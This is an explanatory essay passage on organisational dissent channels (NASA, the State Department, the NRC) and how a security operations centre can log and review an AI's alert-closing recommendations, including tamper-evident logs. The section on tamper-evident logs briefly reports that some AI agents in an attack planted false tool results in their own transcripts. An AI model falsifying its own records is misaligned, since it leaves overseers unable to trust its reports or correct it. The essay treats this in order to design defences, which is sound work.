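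At NASA, the two sides of a dissent write a joint document that sets out the facts they agree on, each side's position and reasons, and what each recommends. The document goes to the next level of management, and the level above that receives notice. If time is short, the two sides can present the case orally and write it up afterwards. The dissenter can appeal as far as the Administrator, who heads the agency.

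The joint document helps because it separates disputes about facts from disputes about how much risk to accept. In Ruth Pell's case, the shift lead and the Tier 2 analyst agreed that the login had passed the second factor. They disagreed about how much that proved and whether blocking her account was worth the risk to the pay run. One phone call settled the first question, but the second depended on how much risk to accept, so no call could have settled it.

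NASA also separates the managers responsible for a project's cost and schedule from those responsible for technical standards. A worried engineer can therefore appeal to someone whose job does not depend on launching on time. In many SOCs, by contrast, the manager who is responsible for the size of the queue also decides whether an objection has merit.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, recommended against launching the shuttle *Discovery* because foam might break off the fuel tank. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if the shuttle had been damaged. *Discovery* launched and returned safely.

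The safe return does not prove that they were wrong, because a launch with a 1 in 100 chance of disaster would still go well 99 times out of 100. An organisation needs many recorded objections before it can tell whose warnings deserve more weight. NASA does not seem to have collected such evidence. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) compared the NRC's processes with those of other organisations and found that NASA's only performance measure was a set of questions in its safety culture surveys.

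### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The State Department created the Dissent Channel in 1971, when many of its staff opposed the Vietnam War. A diplomat who disagrees with a policy can send a message to the Policy Planning Staff, the department's internal think tank, and the diplomat's superiors are not allowed to block it. The Policy Planning Staff should acknowledge the message within two working days and later send a substantive reply. No panel reviews the message, and nobody has to suspend or reconsider the policy.

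This is mainly a reporting mechanism, although it guarantees an answer. That suits disagreements about foreign policy, which often depend on values and political predictions that a technical panel could not settle. It would suit a disputed security alert much less well, because someone can often check the facts, such as whether an employee was really in Lisbon.

In July 2021, 23 staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse and to urge a faster evacuation. Kabul fell about a month later. When a committee of the House of Representatives demanded the message in 2023, the department resisted, arguing that disclosure would discourage future dissent. It eventually let committee members read a version without the signatories' names.

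Congress could not judge the evacuation properly without knowing what officials had been told, but diplomats might write less frankly if they expected politicians to read their messages. Removing the names was a sensible compromise, and a SOC could do the same when it shares old cases for training.

### Who uses these systems, and what happens to them

The Dissenter's *US Government Employees View Dissent Channels As Risky* points out that the NRC, unlike the State Department, publishes how often staff use its dissent processes, what they object to and how the cases end. This makes the NRC a good source of evidence, but the evidence is not encouraging.

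A 2014 survey asked people who had filed formal objections what happened next. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) gives these results:

- Three quarters reported poor performance reviews after raising objections.
- 63% felt excluded from work activities.
- 25% thought they had been passed over for promotion.
- 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them.
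- 32% said their views were fully considered before a decision was made.

People whose objections failed may be more inclined to see an ordinary bad review as revenge. The group was probably small, since King says the formal processes are now used at most about ten times a year. But the agency's inspector general substantiated several of the complaints about performance reviews. According to the survey, believing that retaliation happens can also deter people, whether or not it does.

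The belief seems to have spread well beyond those who filed. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture* cites surveys in which only 15% of NRC staff were willing to raise a safety concern through a differing professional opinion, and 53% said their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. The organisation campaigns for stricter nuclear safety and chose the figures to support its case. The second figure also measures what staff think their colleagues would do, and those colleagues may be more willing to dissent than staff expect.

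It is also uncertain whether the law protects people who use a dissent channel. According to Hastings-Woodhouse, the US Office of Special Counsel, which handles complaints of retaliation against federal whistleblowers, considers the question "untested".

#### Few objections can mean two things

Harrison, who worked in the NRC office that runs both processes, collected more than 400 concerns about them from interviews, surveys and written comments. The agency's tracking data showed how long each case took, which confirmed the complaints about delay. The data could not confirm or refute the other complaints, such as those about the independence or quality of the reviews, so the NRC could not use it to judge whether the processes worked.

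He also warned against measuring success by the number of objections, which can fall because staff settle disagreements early or because they are afraid to object. Similarly, if analysts in a SOC never object to the AI's closures, the AI may be excellent, or the analysts may have learned that objecting is pointless.

An objection can improve a decision only if someone raises it and the review reaches an appropriate conclusion. A SOC can test both steps with seeded cases. If its AI wrongly recommends closing a simulated attack, the SOC can check whether the reviewer objects and whether a senior analyst then accepts the objection.

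### Can someone be assigned to disagree?

If people are afraid to object, an organisation could assign someone to object. This devil's advocate argues against the favoured option whatever their own view, so nobody can blame them for objecting.

In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) compared devil's advocacy with sincere disagreement. Groups came up with more and better solutions when a member sincerely disagreed than when a member played any of the three versions of devil's advocate the researchers tried. In a related experiment, Nemeth and colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of more reasons for the view they already held. One plausible explanation is that people have less reason to think a devil's advocate might be right, since the advocate has been assigned to disagree.

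Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged. An assigned critic still seems to be better than none, but a poor replacement for a colleague who has seen a real problem.

Groups can now easily use a language model as a devil's advocate. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024), groups made decisions using an AI system's recommendations while a language model argued against either the recommendation or the group's majority view. Arguing against the recommendation showed promise in helping groups rely on the AI when it was right and reject it when it was wrong. Adding the devil's advocate usually did not make the work feel much harder.

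This is encouraging, but a SOC has a far lower base rate. In the invented SOC, a model that argued against every closure would be right about once in 19,000 closures. Analysts would soon stop reading its objections, including the one that mattered. It would make more sense to use the model only on high-risk closures and have it name a record to check or a phone call to make that could settle the question. An objection such as "The reply came from the suspect account, so call her" is useful even if the model objects only because it was told to.

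A blind first judgment is closer to sincere dissent. A reviewer who writes "escalate" before seeing the AI's verdict actually thinks the alert looks suspicious, and can record that view without having to start an argument.

### What to log when an AI makes the recommendation

A log of AI-assisted decisions needs at least four entries for each reviewed alert:

- the AI's original verdict and reasons, which nobody can edit;
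- the reviewer's blind first judgment;
- the final decision and the reason for it;
- what the SOC later learned about the alert, including how it found out.

Logging only overrides, the cases where a reviewer rejects the AI's recommendation, makes agreement the easy choice. Many organisations would be tempted to do this because overrides are rare. Under such a system, an analyst who agrees only has to click once, while one who disagrees has to write an explanation, appears in a report and may have to defend the decision if the alert turns out to be harmless. The annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe suggests that this extra effort matters.

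An override log can also make the review process look much better than it is. Suppose a SOC plants 100 simulated attacks that its AI wrongly recommends closing. The table shows what the reviewers first wrote and what they finally decided.

| Blind first judgment | Finally escalated | Finally closed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Close | 5 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

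An override log would contain only the 50 cases that reviewers finally escalated, all of them correct decisions. The full log also records that reviewers initially recognised 70 attacks, then changed their minds about 25 of them after seeing the AI's recommendation. The provenance check or a second channel may have helped them find another five, but overall the AI's advice made them worse at catching the attacks it had missed.

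The 25 switches are the most useful cases in the table. The SOC can check which of the AI's reasons persuaded reviewers and whether the records supported those reasons. It should do the same for harmless alerts, where switching to the AI's verdict is usually right and avoids an unnecessary investigation. Treating every switch as a mistake would teach reviewers to defend their first guess.

The software can make agreeing and disagreeing equally easy by asking for one short reason in both cases. An analyst might write "Close: travel booking confirms Lisbon" or "Escalate: no booking". If writing a reason every time is too much work, the SOC can require one for only a random sample of agreements.

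The last entry needs care because the outcome of most closed alerts is never known. When nobody knows the outcome, the entry should be blank. "No further alerts" is much weaker evidence than "employee confirmed the login by phone", so the log should not record both as "correct".

A SOC that copied the EU AI Act's logging rules for face recognition could show who approved a closure, but not whether the AI had changed that person's mind.

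#### Who may use the log

Managers can use the same entries that reveal a fault in the AI to rank employees. If they count overrides that turned out to be unnecessary, analysts will override the AI less often. The NRC's rules forbid performance appraisals that reflect negatively on someone's use of its dissent process, but the 2014 survey suggests that such a rule is hard to enforce.

A SOC could show the entries without names to the team that improves the AI, and let an analyst's manager see them only for a stated reason. It should also send unresolved objections to someone other than the person whose decision is disputed. Anyone who objects should be able to see the answer, or they will have little reason to object again.

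### Tamper-evident logs and their limits

A dissent record protects nobody if a manager can change it unnoticed after a breach. AI agents are a newer threat to records. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack planted false tool results in their own transcripts. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) responds to that incident with a design for logs that reveal later changes.

The method relies on a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that software calculates from a file. Changing a single character of the file produces a completely different fingerprint. The system works as follows:

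1. It captures an event, such as an analyst's approval, and puts it into a standard format, so that the same event always produces the same fingerprint.
2. It calculates the fingerprint and stores it somewhere that the people and agents involved do not control. Brömme proposes a blockchain, but a trusted timestamping service could also do the job.
3. It keeps the event itself in the organisation's own storage, because it may contain private information.
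4. An auditor later recalculates the fingerprint and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the file has changed.

Each entry can also contain the fingerprint of the entry before it. Removing or rearranging entries then breaks the chain.

This could show that a reviewer's first judgment existed before the AI's verdict appeared, as long as the system stored the fingerprint before showing the verdict. But if an entry contains only "close" or "escalate", anyone can calculate both fingerprints and see which one matches, so the software has to add a secret random number to each entry before calculating its fingerprint.

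Brömme is clear that such a log can show that a record has not changed since the system stored its fingerprint, but not that the record was true. A perfect log of Pell's case would preserve the message "Yes, in Lisbon until Friday" exactly as the attacker wrote it. Compromised logging software could also have stored a false record from the start. Nor can the log recover an event that nobody recorded, such as an objection an analyst made in the corridor.

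A SOC can partly check for missing entries by comparing its decision log with an independent list of what the log should contain. If the detection software produced 400 alerts on Tuesday and the log covers 391, someone needs to find the other nine. The SOC can't check for missing dissent this way, because no other system counts how many people disagreed.

Brömme's paper describes a design but reports no tests of its performance or security. For most SOCs, a reasonable start would be a simpler system that copies each entry to a server controlled by another team. The SOC would still have to trust that team, but nobody could rewrite a case's history alone.

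### The case against writing everything down

Banks face a similar question when their software flags unusual transactions. Staff decide whether to send the authorities a suspicious activity report, and deciding not to is equivalent to closing a security alert. Regulators had long encouraged banks to document decisions not to report, and many banks wrote detailed explanations in case an examiner later questioned them.

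In October 2025, the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) and four banking regulators clarified that banks do not have to document a decision not to file a report. If a bank does document one, a short statement will usually be enough, though a complex investigation may justify more. The agencies wanted to let banks spend their effort on work more valuable to law enforcement.

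The argument also applies to SOCs. If people reviewed all 94,910 closures in the invented SOC and spent two minutes explaining each, the explanations would take about 3,160 hours a year, nearly the work of two full-time analysts, and almost all would concern harmless events. People who have to write thousands of explanations will start to paste in standard phrases, and a log full of "reviewed, no issues found" can make a careless review look careful. Long records also contain more private information that someone could leak or misuse.

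The counterargument is that decisions not to act include the missed threats. A bank that keeps no record of why it didn't file a report will find it harder to learn from overlooking a money launderer. Under FinCEN's guidance, banks have no legal duty to keep these records, but the records may still be useful to them. Banks also differ from SOCs because they can often reconstruct a transaction years later, while a SOC's login records may expire after 30 days.

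Most of the time goes into writing prose, which a SOC can largely avoid. Software can automatically store the AI's verdict, the time and the evidence the AI used. Choosing a first judgment and a reason from a short list might take an analyst five seconds, or about 130 hours a year for all 94,910 closures. Analysts can then write full explanations only for closures that meet a mandatory escalation rule, unresolved disagreements, and cases where they changed their minds after seeing the AI's answer.
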